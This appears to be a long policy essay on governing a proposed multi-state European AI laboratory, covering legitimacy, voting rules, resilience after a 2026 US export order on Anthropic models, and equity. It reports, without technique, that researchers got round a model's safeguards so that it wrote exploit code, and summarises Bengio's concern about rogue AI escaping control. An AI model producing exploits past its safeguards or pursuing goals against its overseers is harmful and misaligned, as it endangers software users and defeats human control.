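As Schmidt argues, a corrupt or biased process also casts doubt on input and output legitimacy. If a supplier had bribed two council members, people would reasonably doubt both that the council represented them and that the model was the best one for the money. Process legitimacy is also the only kind that founders can largely secure in advance, by writing good rules.

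### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The standard requires more than the lawful consent of states, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. It does not require global democracy, since no worldwide public deliberates together and there is no structure for it to vote through. It is also less demanding than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions that work.

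They wrote about institutions that issue rules and penalize breaking them. A lab that only offers a model gives people few rules to obey. It comes closest to governing when it sets the terms on which whole populations get AI, or releases something that endangers people who never used it. The standard fits those decisions well.

Legitimacy starts with the consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. This consent must be ongoing, which governments could arrange by renewing the founding treaty at intervals. It must also be reasonably voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that small states join the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would hurt them so much. Finland could leave EFAI today and lose little, so its membership is good evidence of consent. If Finnish hospitals and ministries came to depend on the laboratory's models, leaving would be harder and staying would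 be much weaker evidence of consent. The laboratory's success would therefore weaken its claim to rest on consent, unless departing members could keep a working copy of the model. Belfield's American-led partnership would have this problem from the start, since access to advanced chips is a key incentive for joining it.

Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A research laboratory would rarely do this itself, but it could help a member government do so. If one government's police adapted the model to hunt down journalists and the laboratory kept sending updates, the laboratory would be taking part in the abuse. To prevent this, it would need the power to refuse its founders and a director whom the offending government couldn't dismiss.

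Comparative benefit means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. A laboratory's legitimacy therefore depends partly on its engineering. If it spent billions on reproducing a model anyone could download, it would have a poor claim to authority, however democratic its council. A laboratory whose model was somewhat behind the best on the market could still meet this standard if its members needed a secure supply.

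An institution lacks integrity when its conduct departs grossly from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil to buy humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN bodies allegedly failed to follow their own accountability procedures. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A joint laboratory would also lack integrity if its charter required safety tests before every release and the council waived them because a large member wanted a faster release. EFAI has promised open science. If it later found good reasons for secrecy, it would do better to change that promise publicly than to let it lapse.

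Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of these three conditions it meets and the better it meets them. But outsiders often can't tell whether it meets them, because the staff know far more than anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that a legitimate institution must give outsiders the information they need to judge it and to dispute its goals. They compare an institution that refuses with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. An AI laboratory has better reasons for secrecy than the seller, since published weights can't be recalled, but it could still let independent testers examine its models and publish their conclusions.

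### From the voter to the researcher

A Finnish voter might care whether the laboratory's model will explain how to get an abortion pill, which Dutch and Polish law treat very differently. The voter helps elect a parliament, mostly on other issues. Parliament approves the laboratory's funding as part of a much larger budget and can remove the minister responsible. The minister, or more likely an official, sits on a governing council with representatives of six other governments. The council appoints a director, who hires the researchers who write the examples and scoring rules from which the model learns what to refuse.

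Buchanan and Keohane observe that such a chain is easy to trace, but that the popular will has so little effect by the end that control is merely nominal. International institutions make the chain longer, and EU law adds more links. The European Parliament and Council (2022) adopted the law on EDICs, but the Commission sets up each one. Three years after the Parliament voted on the legal form, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up a consortium on shared digital infrastructure, after four of EFAI's founders had applied and a committee of member states had approved.

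Control weakens most in the council and inside the laboratory. If the council decides by majority, the Finnish minister can be outvoted. Parliament can then dismiss the minister but can't change the result, and the minister can always blame the other six. Requiring unanimity would restore parliament's control, but it would also let any government stop the laboratory's work. Inside the laboratory, control is limited by what council members can know. They can approve a policy on which requests the model should refuse, but they can't check thousands of training examples, and the trained model may apply the policy in ways that nobody intended.

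Some of these problems could be fixed. Finland's parliament has a Grand Committee that instructs ministers before they negotiate in Brussels, and it could do the same before council votes. Independent testers could report to parliaments on whether the models follow the approved policy. This fits Buchanan and Keohane's recommendation that outside groups do the monitoring and legislatures impose the penalties. The council may not need to decide the abortion question. If each country adapts the shared model for its own public services, as Tan and colleagues propose, Dutch and Polish authorities can answer it separately, and they are much closer to the voters concerned than the council is. That won't work for decisions such as releasing the weights, which one member can't make only for itself.

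### Dahl's doubt and Moravcsik's reply

The American democratic theorist Robert Dahl doubted that any such repairs could make an international organisation democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens barely control foreign policy even in well-run democracies, because few people follow it and political elites settle most of it among themselves. He thought international organisations were even more remote from citizens, since they lack parties that compete for office and a public debate that crosses borders, and their members' citizens have too little in common to accept defeat easily. Dahl called them "bureaucratic bargaining systems". He did not want states to abandon them, but he wanted supporters to count the loss of democratic control as a real disadvantage.

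Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who has defended the European Union, replied in *Is There a "Democratic Deficit" in World Politics?* (2004) that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no national government meets. Democracies routinely hand decisions to central banks, constitutional courts and technical regulators, often to protect the public from well-organised minorities. International bodies mostly do similar work, with narrow powers and oversight from national governments. Voters who accept an independent central bank at home have no special reason to object to an international body that works in a similar way.

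The reply is convincing for much of what a laboratory does. Voters don't need to choose its cooling system or set its researchers' salaries. The reply is less convincing for decisions about whom the models should serve and which dangers are acceptable. These decisions set the laboratory's goals, whereas a central bank pursues a goal that elected politicians gave it. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal make a related distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes, and argue that to be legitimate it must also meet at least a democratic minimum. This minimum is more demanding for a body that sets society's aims than for one that carries them out. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it.

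For a joint laboratory, this suggests that parliaments should approve a short charter covering its purposes, its users and the risks that would block a release, and leave the rest to the director. Some of the decisions left to the director will turn out to be political. Choosing training data, for example, looks technical but can change a model's values. The council would therefore need the power to call in such decisions.

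### Counting votes among seven states

Dahl also pointed out that no voting system can give every citizen equal weight and still protect small countries from being consistently outvoted. The table illustrates this conflict among EFAI's founders, using rounded Eurostat figures for population at the start of 2025 and gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024. GDP stands in for financial contributions, on the assumption that richer economies would pay proportionally more.

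| Founding state | Population (millions) | One vote per state | Votes by population | Votes by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 | 14.3% | 30.7% | 36.7% |
| France | 68.6 | 14.3% | 25.2% | 24.8% |
| Italy | 58.9 | 14.3% | 21.7% | 18.6% |
| Poland | 36.5 | 14.3% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | 14.3% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Finland | 5.6 | 14.3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

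With one vote per state, a resident of Luxembourg has about 120 times the voting weight of a resident of Germany. The four smallest states, with 22% of the population, can outvote the three largest. CERN has nevertheless worked for decades with one vote per state and fees that rise with national income. But an AI lab would decide what millions of people may ask its models, a kind of decision CERN doesn't make.

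Weighting votes by population treats residents equally but shuts out the small states. Germany and France together have 56% of the votes and could decide everything by simple majority. Finland and Luxembourg could never change a result, because no combination of the other five states comes close enough to half the votes for theirs to create a majority. Luxembourg was in this position in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973, when its vote could not affect any decision taken by qualified majority.

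Allocating votes by GDP instead of population halves Poland's share and gives a German resident more than twice the weight of a Polish one. Under a simple majority, though, the same coalitions win either way. The percentages would matter a good deal in a negotiation over prestige, but they would affect the outcome of votes only if the founders set a higher threshold.

Allocating votes by actual contribution raises a further difficulty, because most of the announced cash is private. According to the Élysée, companies including Schwarz Digits and AMD have committed €800 million over five years, while the states plan to supply 100 million hours of computing time on AI chips each year, or 500 million hours over five years. Leaving aside any EU grant, the states would have contributed more than the companies only if each hour were valued at more than €1.60, so whoever set that value would decide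 who held the majority. Even among governments, payment is a poor basis for authority over the public. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

A double majority would work better. The Council of the European Union passes most laws when 55% of states agree and those states contain 65% of the population. Among the seven, that would mean at least four states with 65% of residents. Residents' votes would still be unequal, but the three largest states would need a fourth, which could be Luxembourg, and the four smallest couldn't act alone. No single state would have a veto, not even Germany.

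Equal votes may also be unfair when one member has far more to lose than another. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, presses this point against Thomas Christiano, who wants democracies to make international law by fair and voluntary agreement. Lefkowitz thinks the advantage of that approach over global democracy is that each state can decide whether to enter an agreement at all. If Finland depended on the laboratory while France had its own national champion, Finland would have more at stake. No formula based on population or money would reflect that difference, so Finland's best protection would be the ability to leave.

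The founders should publish whatever formula they choose. The European Commission's decision on the earlier consortium includes the essential elements of the consortium's statutes. These tie each member's liability for debts and share of leftover assets to what it has paid in, but they do not include the voting weights.

### Who should belong

Every voting rule presupposes a list of voters. Beneš, in *Input and output legitimacy of the EU revisited*, criticizes scholars for concentrating on who governs and for whom, and neglecting who is governed. It isn't obvious who is governed by a laboratory whose products can cross any border.

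One view is that everyone the lab affects should have a say in it. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, argues that the catastrophic risks of transformative AI are global and that societies should manage it as a global public good. If a released model could help start a pandemic, people in Lagos have as much at stake as people in Lyon. But giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect would soon mean including the whole world, even governments that don't represent their own people. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, as Buchanan and Keohane say of global institutions generally. It helps to distinguish the people a lab affects from those it governs. A start-up that loses customers to a free public model is affected but has no claim to a vote on that ground, while a hospital that runs on the model has a much better claim.

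Admitting only democracies avoids giving tyrants a veto and means that each member's citizens have some say, through their government, in authorising the lab. But democratic governments answer to their own voters rather than to people elsewhere. Buchanan and Keohane add that democracies tend to be richer than other states, so making the lab accountable only to democracies may even harm the world's poorest people.

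Restricting membership to those who pay discourages free-riding, and it is reasonable for those who bear the cost to control the budget. But paying for a laboratory doesn't create a right to govern outsiders, and a flat fee would exclude poor democracies. It is probably best to open voting membership to any democracy that pays a share scaled to its national income, and to offer observer seats to others. The earlier consortium provides a precedent, since Slovenia intended to join it as an observer. Observers can't vote, but they can see how the council works and warn their own public.

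### When a member stops being democratic

On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a member government that persecuted its opponents and rigged its elections could no longer give the laboratory any legitimacy. That government would still have its votes, and perhaps a data centre and a copy of the weights. The laboratory would need to agree on a rule for such cases in advance, because nobody could negotiate one calmly afterwards.

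The European Union's rule for suspending a state's votes is hard to use, because all the other governments must first agree that the state has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The Commission opened the preliminary stage against Poland in 2017 over the independence of its courts, but Hungary promised to block any sanction. Poland's votes were never suspended, and the Commission closed the procedure in 2024 after a change of government. Under this rule, two backsliding members can protect each other. A joint laboratory could instead let an independent court or panel decide whether a member has committed such a breach, and let a large majority of the other members act on the decision.

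Suspending a member's votes is easier than withdrawing its access to a model. When an ordinary consortium breaks up, its members can divide the assets in proportion to what they paid, but anyone who receives a copy of a model has all of it. Members could keep the most dangerous weights at a few sites under joint control, although this would make the other members more dependent on the states hosting those sites. They should also treat a suspended government differently from its people. It is reasonable to cut a regime off from new models and from the council, but cutting off the country's hospitals would punish patients for an election stolen from them.

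### What outsiders are owed

Most people affected by a successful lab would live outside its member states. A resident of Lyon would have a small say through the French government, but a resident of Nairobi would have no more say over seven European governments than over OpenAI. Replacing a private American developer with a public European one would not by itself make the developer's power over Kenyans more legitimate.

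Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution can be legitimate without involving everyone it affects, but they require it to respect outsiders' basic rights, justify its more important policies in public and give its critics time to respond. A joint laboratory could meet these requirements by publishing its reasons before a risky release, inviting objections from abroad and giving foreign users notice before it withdrew a model. It could also let a Kenyan hospital bring a complaint to the same independent panel as a German one.

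Outsiders' claims to a share of the technology are harder to settle. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it can perform it and nobody else is doing so. The laboratory would not become illegitimate just because it could have served the whole world and didn't. But if it invited foreign hospitals to rely on its models, it would acquire duties to them that its members could not cancel overnight by a vote.

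## Resilience: keeping AI available when a supplier or a state fails

A society is resilient if it can keep its essential functions going when a supplier, a system or a government fails, and can recover afterwards. If a hospital loses the model that drafts its discharge letters, its doctors can write them by hand, and patients will just wait longer. If the hospital also loses a model that reads its scans, and most of its radiologists have retired since the model was introduced, it may have no other way to get the scans read.

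Politicians often treat resilience as the same thing as self-sufficiency, sovereignty or security, but these are different aims. Self-sufficiency means making everything at home. A country that trained and ran all its models in one domestic data centre would be self-sufficient but could lose them all in a single fire, while a country that bought from four suppliers under four governments would be dependent but hard to cut off. Sovereignty is the power to decide for oneself. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes "sovereign AI" as the idea that countries should control their own models, computing infrastructure and data. A government could have all that control and still run the system badly. Security is protection against people who mean harm. It sometimes reduces resilience, since switching off a model that criminals could misuse also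 takes it away from everyone else.

Dependence is dangerous when a single supplier can stop without notice and nobody can replace it in time. Hospitals depend on others for drugs, scanners and electricity, and they cope by keeping stocks, generators and second suppliers. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, defending the Commission's plans for technological sovereignty, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids. That is too strong as a claim about resilience.

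### Seven ways to lose a model

Outages are probably the most common failure and usually the shortest. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights worldwide. Sitaraman and Pascal cite it in *The National Security Case for Public AI* as a warning to governments and utilities that rely on one provider for basic operations.

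A supplier can also go bankrupt, although customers usually get some warning and a buyer may keep the service running. A sole supplier can raise its prices and demand concessions because the customer has no alternative, which Sitaraman and Pascal call the "lock in" problem. Or it can refuse to provide the service. Elon Musk acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and Sitaraman and Pascal ask whether one person should be able to undermine government policy in a major war.

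The supplier's government may order it to stop supplying the model. The model may have a defect, such as a tendency to misread certain drug doses, that is in every copy and so affects every user. Finally, democracy may collapse in the country that hosts the model, and the new rulers could cut off foreigners or use the model against their own citizens.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend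 access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the US order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

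The order gave no details of the national security concern, so most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic, an interested party. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Stanciuc also mentions a "jailbreak" (a way to get round a model's safeguards) that a well-known figure had published on X two days before the order. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted to stop the model for everyone and used export controls to do so.

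Anthropic complied but objected that the technique was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. In later tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that if such a minor finding justified a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing frontier models. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. A better process might give users more notice, but they would still sometimes lose access to a model.

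The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed in exchange to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Governments of other countries had no part in setting the terms on which their users got the model back.

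The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". NATO lost its access to Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, that the risks were a shared challenge and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

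Others wanted Europe to build AI capacity. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can switch it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a consortium that would pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

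A single order that the government reversed within three weeks is weak evidence that such orders will become routine. Some of the alarm was also exaggerated. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but the model had been public for only three days, so hospitals can hardly have come to depend on it. Shamir judged at the time that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and Europeans had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. The main exception was cyber-defence, since defenders need the best available tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. The episode is much stronger evidence that the American government can cut off its allies within hours and without asking them.

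### When a government causes the failure

A state caused the failure in June 2026, and public ownership alone would not have prevented it. If the American public had owned Anthropic, the Commerce Department could have stopped foreign access at least as easily. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI so that the US government doesn't have to depend on private companies. They also favour restrictions on foreign ownership and accept export controls. Their plan might make the US government more resilient, but it would not help foreign governments such as Finland's.

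The table considers a Finnish hospital that normally uses an American company's model, and compares three possible backups.

| What fails | A second American company | A Finnish public laboratory | A laboratory run by several states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first company has an outage, goes bankrupt, raises its price or withdraws | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The US government orders a cut-off | Helps only if the order spares it | Helps if it can run without American suppliers | Helps if it can run without American suppliers |
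| The first company's model has a defect | Helps if its own model doesn't share the defect | Helps if its own model doesn't share the defect | Helps if its own model doesn't share the defect |
| Democracy collapses in the backup's host state | Fails | Fails | Helps if other members hold working copies |

A second private supplier is probably the cheapest protection against ordinary business failures. The main reason for a public backup is to protect against governments' actions, and the main reason to spread it over several countries is that the host state could collapse. Sharing the backup also makes it affordable for countries such as Finland, which could not train a frontier model alone.

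*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this power comes from. Many global networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and the domestic institutions to exercise that authority. It can then gather valuable information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States met both conditions in June, because Anthropic is an American company and the Commerce Department already had a system of export controls. But the paper treats the chokepoint effect as a way of coercing adversaries, whereas this order hit allies and its stated purpose was security, so the theory explains the government's ability to issue the order better than its reasons for doing so.

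Farrell and Newman's case of SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, is a warning for anyone designing a joint laboratory. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. In November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions that the EU opposed. Although SWIFT was European and jointly owned, it depended too heavily on the American financial system to risk a break with it. A European laboratory that depended as heavily on an American chip supplier would be in much the same position.

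### Bengio's network of laboratories

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considered the failure of a state in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), three years before the June order. He was mainly concerned with rogue AI, meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. Regulation might not prevent every such system, so he wanted a group of democracies to develop defensive AI that could counter one.

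Independent non-profit laboratories in several countries would do this work. Governments would provide most of the money but not control the laboratories, because a government might use them to dominate other countries or its opponents at home. Commercial owners would also have a conflict of interest, since a less autonomous AI may be safer but has fewer uses that customers will pay for. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their rules and safety standards, and perhaps pool their computing power and part of their funding. The laboratories would share their results with one another but keep sensitive ones from outsiders, so that attackers could not study the defences.

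The main argument for having several laboratories is that they avoid single points of failure, parts whose failure brings down the whole system. If one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then collapsed, everyone would be in danger. In a network, the remaining members would have systems of comparable power. If one laboratory lost control of an AI, that AI would face several others at least as capable. A single strong authority over all the laboratories would be another single point of failure, which is why Bengio wants them to be independent. A laboratory that kept an important discovery to itself would also be a single point of failure.

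Bengio's argument is about preventing domination and catastrophe. A network that did only secret defensive research would not keep a Finnish hospital's software running. It could do so if each member state also held a working copy of a general-purpose model and enough machines to run it.

Sharing results has drawbacks even for Bengio's purpose. A member that became a dictatorship would keep everything the others had given it, so the network would create a balance of power between that member and the rest without removing the threat. Spies would have more places to steal from. Laboratories that had adopted one another's methods might also all make the same mistake, and then the defensive AIs could go wrong in the same way as the system they were meant to stop.

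A single laboratory would be cheaper than several and would concentrate scarce talent. On the Oxford projection for 2028, training one frontier model would cost $6.6 billion, while three laboratories each training their own would together spend $19.8 billion. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the compromise of training one model and running copies in several countries.

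Copies of a model in several countries protect users against an outage, a seizure or a government order, but not against a defect in the model, because every copy has it. Only a separately trained model offers much protection against such defects. One training programme with independent copies is probably the better place to start if the main aim is to keep hospitals and ministries running. Bengio's separate laboratories make more sense if the main fear is a flawed or uncontrollable model.

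If every member can keep running its copy whatever the others decide, nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A central body with the power to withdraw it everywhere would solve this problem but create a single point of failure, because a government that gained control of that body could do what the Commerce Department did in June. The founders could limit this risk by requiring several members to agree before a recall, but that would slow the response in an emergency.

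### What a backup is worth

Countries without frontier AI face what *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* calls the dependency dilemma. If they rely on foreign systems, others can cut them off, and if they hold back from using AI, they may fall steadily further behind. A backup offers a way out, because a country can use the best American model every day and have something else ready if it disappears. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often people would need the backup and how much it would add. A simple formula for its expected yearly benefit *B* is:

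*B* = *p* × *d* × *L* × *q* × (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *d* is its length in days, and *L* is the loss per day if people had nothing to fall back on. The variable *q* is the share of that loss that the new backup would recover beyond what existing backups would, and *c* is the chance that the new backup fails too if the main system has failed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a cut-off lasting 19 days, as the one in June 2026 did, that each day would cost €500 million, and that *c* is 30%. All these values except the 19 days are invented. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 19 × €500 million, or €950 million a year. If the backup recovers an extra 60% of the loss (*q* = 60%), its benefit is €950 million × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or €399 million a year. If *q* is only 10%, the benefit falls to €66.5 million a year. A backup that costs €300 million a year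 is therefore worth buying in the first case but not the second, and it breaks even when *q* is about 45%.

The June order suggests that *q* can be very low. People who lost Fable 5 still had Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models and open-weight models that were only months behind, so a public model would have added little. It could have added more if Washington had cut off every American model and Europeans had relied on them for essential work. Even then, a public model no better than the ones people can already download would add nothing as a model. Its owner might still provide enough computing power to run a replacement for millions of people at once, which a downloaded file does not include.

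Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centres. This makes sense for a public laboratory building a backup, except perhaps in cyber-defence, where a defender with a weaker model than the attacker's could miss what the attacker finds.

A backup also has to be ready. If hospitals needed ten days to connect their systems to it, it would help for only nine of the 19 days, and the benefit in the favourable case would fall from €399 million to €189 million, well below the cost. Hospitals would probably be slow to connect to a laboratory that published excellent models but had no customers in normal times, which is a reason for them to send it some of their ordinary work.

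Rare but long failures may matter more than short ones. At the same *L*, a year-long cut-off with a 1% yearly chance would have an expected loss of €1.825 billion a year, almost twice that of the 19-day cut-off. The true figure would be lower because people would find substitutes over a year, but a government that planned only for a repeat of the June 2026 cut-off could still miss most of the risk.

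Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. There has been only one cut-off of this kind, so *p* is hard to estimate from past events. To estimate *L*, governments would need to know which public services use which models. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) calls for audits of such dependencies across the public sector. These audits would be cheap, and they would be useful even if no one built a laboratory.

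The largest proposals are also hard to justify under this formula by resilience alone. CERN for AI would cost at least €10 billion a year over its first three years. With the favourable values above, *L* would have to be about €12.5 billion a day, roughly a quarter of the EU's daily economic output, for the benefit to match that cost. The formula leaves out the value of the project's research, and a good backup might also discourage cut-offs and help its owners bargain for guaranteed access to American models, which the formula doesn't count either.

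### Why the backup may fail too

Correlated failure occurs when a main system and its backup fail from the same cause. In the favourable case above, the backup costs more than it saves once *c* exceeds about 47%. Public ownership does little by itself to keep *c* low, since a public laboratory may buy the same chips, rent the same servers and train on the same data as the companies it is supposed to replace.

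Cloud services can spread a failure immediately. Fable 5 was available from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but a customer with access through two of these companies lost both on the same evening. A public model running on servers managed by an American company would be vulnerable to a similar order, even if the servers were in Finland. Nolan reports that the EU relies on foreign providers for 70% of its cloud computing, and that under the Commission's proposed rules only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The European AI Forum warns that even the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models, could deepen this dependence if they relied on foreign cloud companies.

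Dependence on foreign chips would weaken a backup more slowly. Chips that a laboratory already owns keep running when the United States stops issuing export licences, so the backup could easily survive a 19-day dispute. In a dispute lasting years, it could not replace worn-out machines or train competitive new models, and *c* would rise towards 1.

Such a dispute is plausible. Shamir notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put western European countries in a favoured group for advanced chips and much of eastern Europe in a more restricted one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. If it had survived, Poland and Luxembourg, two of the seven founders of the EFAI laboratory, would have been in the restricted group. AMD, one of EFAI's private backers, is also subject to US export controls. Europe and its partners have some leverage, because the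 supply chain for advanced chips also runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A laboratory could also keep spare chips, although they lose value quickly.

Shared data and methods are a problem mainly because they can give different systems the same defects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It first compares this to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Its main result is that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong.

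In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators.

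The result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it doesn't carry over directly to hospitals, where one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's. The harm may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. For resilience, the useful lesson is that a second copy of the same system provides no independent check on the first one's judgement.

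*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how far systems fail together by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of patients. If their errors were independent, they would both misjudge the same 1% of patients. If they both misjudge the same 4%, the ratio is 4. The chance that the backup is wrong about a patient whom the main model has misjudged, which is *c* for this kind of failure, is then 4% divided by 10%, or 40%.

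They tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one group, the models all learned from the same examples. In the other, they learned from separate samples of the same data. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often, with some exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, so a government that compared only the accuracy of its main and backup models would not notice the problem.

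When the systems shared a base model, the results were mixed. Image classifiers that Bommasani and colleagues built on a shared base model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch on one small dataset, perhaps because the base model had learned from much more varied data. Among the classifiers with a shared base, retraining the whole model led to fewer shared failures than leaving it unchanged. These results are mildly encouraging for plans in which each country adapts a common model, but the experiments used small classifiers that are now far out of date.

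Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on standard tests and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the study found no publicly stated link between them. Agreement was higher between models that shared characteristics and between models that were more accurate. This suggests that as a public model gets closer to the frontier, its mistakes may come to resemble those of the models it is supposed to back up. The figures are not estimates of *c*, however, because they count only questions that both models got wrong.

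*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) predicted that large models trained on the same datasets would probably learn similar errors, but added that this was not inevitable. A laboratory could choose different data, training methods and tests, though it would then lose some of the savings from building on existing work. The Airbus for AI proposal would instead start from existing open models, which keeps the first stage cheap but carries over any flaws in them. A laboratory built this way could protect its members well against an order from the US government but poorly against a defect in the models it started from.

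## Equity: who gets access and who gains

Equity is fairness in who gets access to AI and who shares its benefits and burdens. A backup model could keep Finnish hospitals running without helping a clinic in Malawi that has no model in the first place. People who call AI inequitable may mean any of four gaps, and a policy can close one without narrowing the other three.

### Four gaps

Access to models is the smallest gap. Dennis, Manning and colleagues noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. Price was a bigger obstacle. A year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240 everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. OpenAI has since introduced cheaper plans in some places, starting with one in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees (under $5) a month.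 But discounts don't help people without an internet connection, who make up an estimated third of the world's population, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026).

The ability to build models is much more concentrated. According to the Tony Blair Institute, Europe and North America have about 60% of the world's servers and 17% of its people, or roughly seven times as many servers per person as the rest of the world. Some countries also lose many of the researchers they train. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

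Income from AI goes mainly to the owners and employees of the companies that make chips, run data centres and sell models. A school in Accra may get good value from tutoring software, but much of what it pays will end up abroad. A country can therefore have excellent access to AI and still earn almost nothing from the industry.

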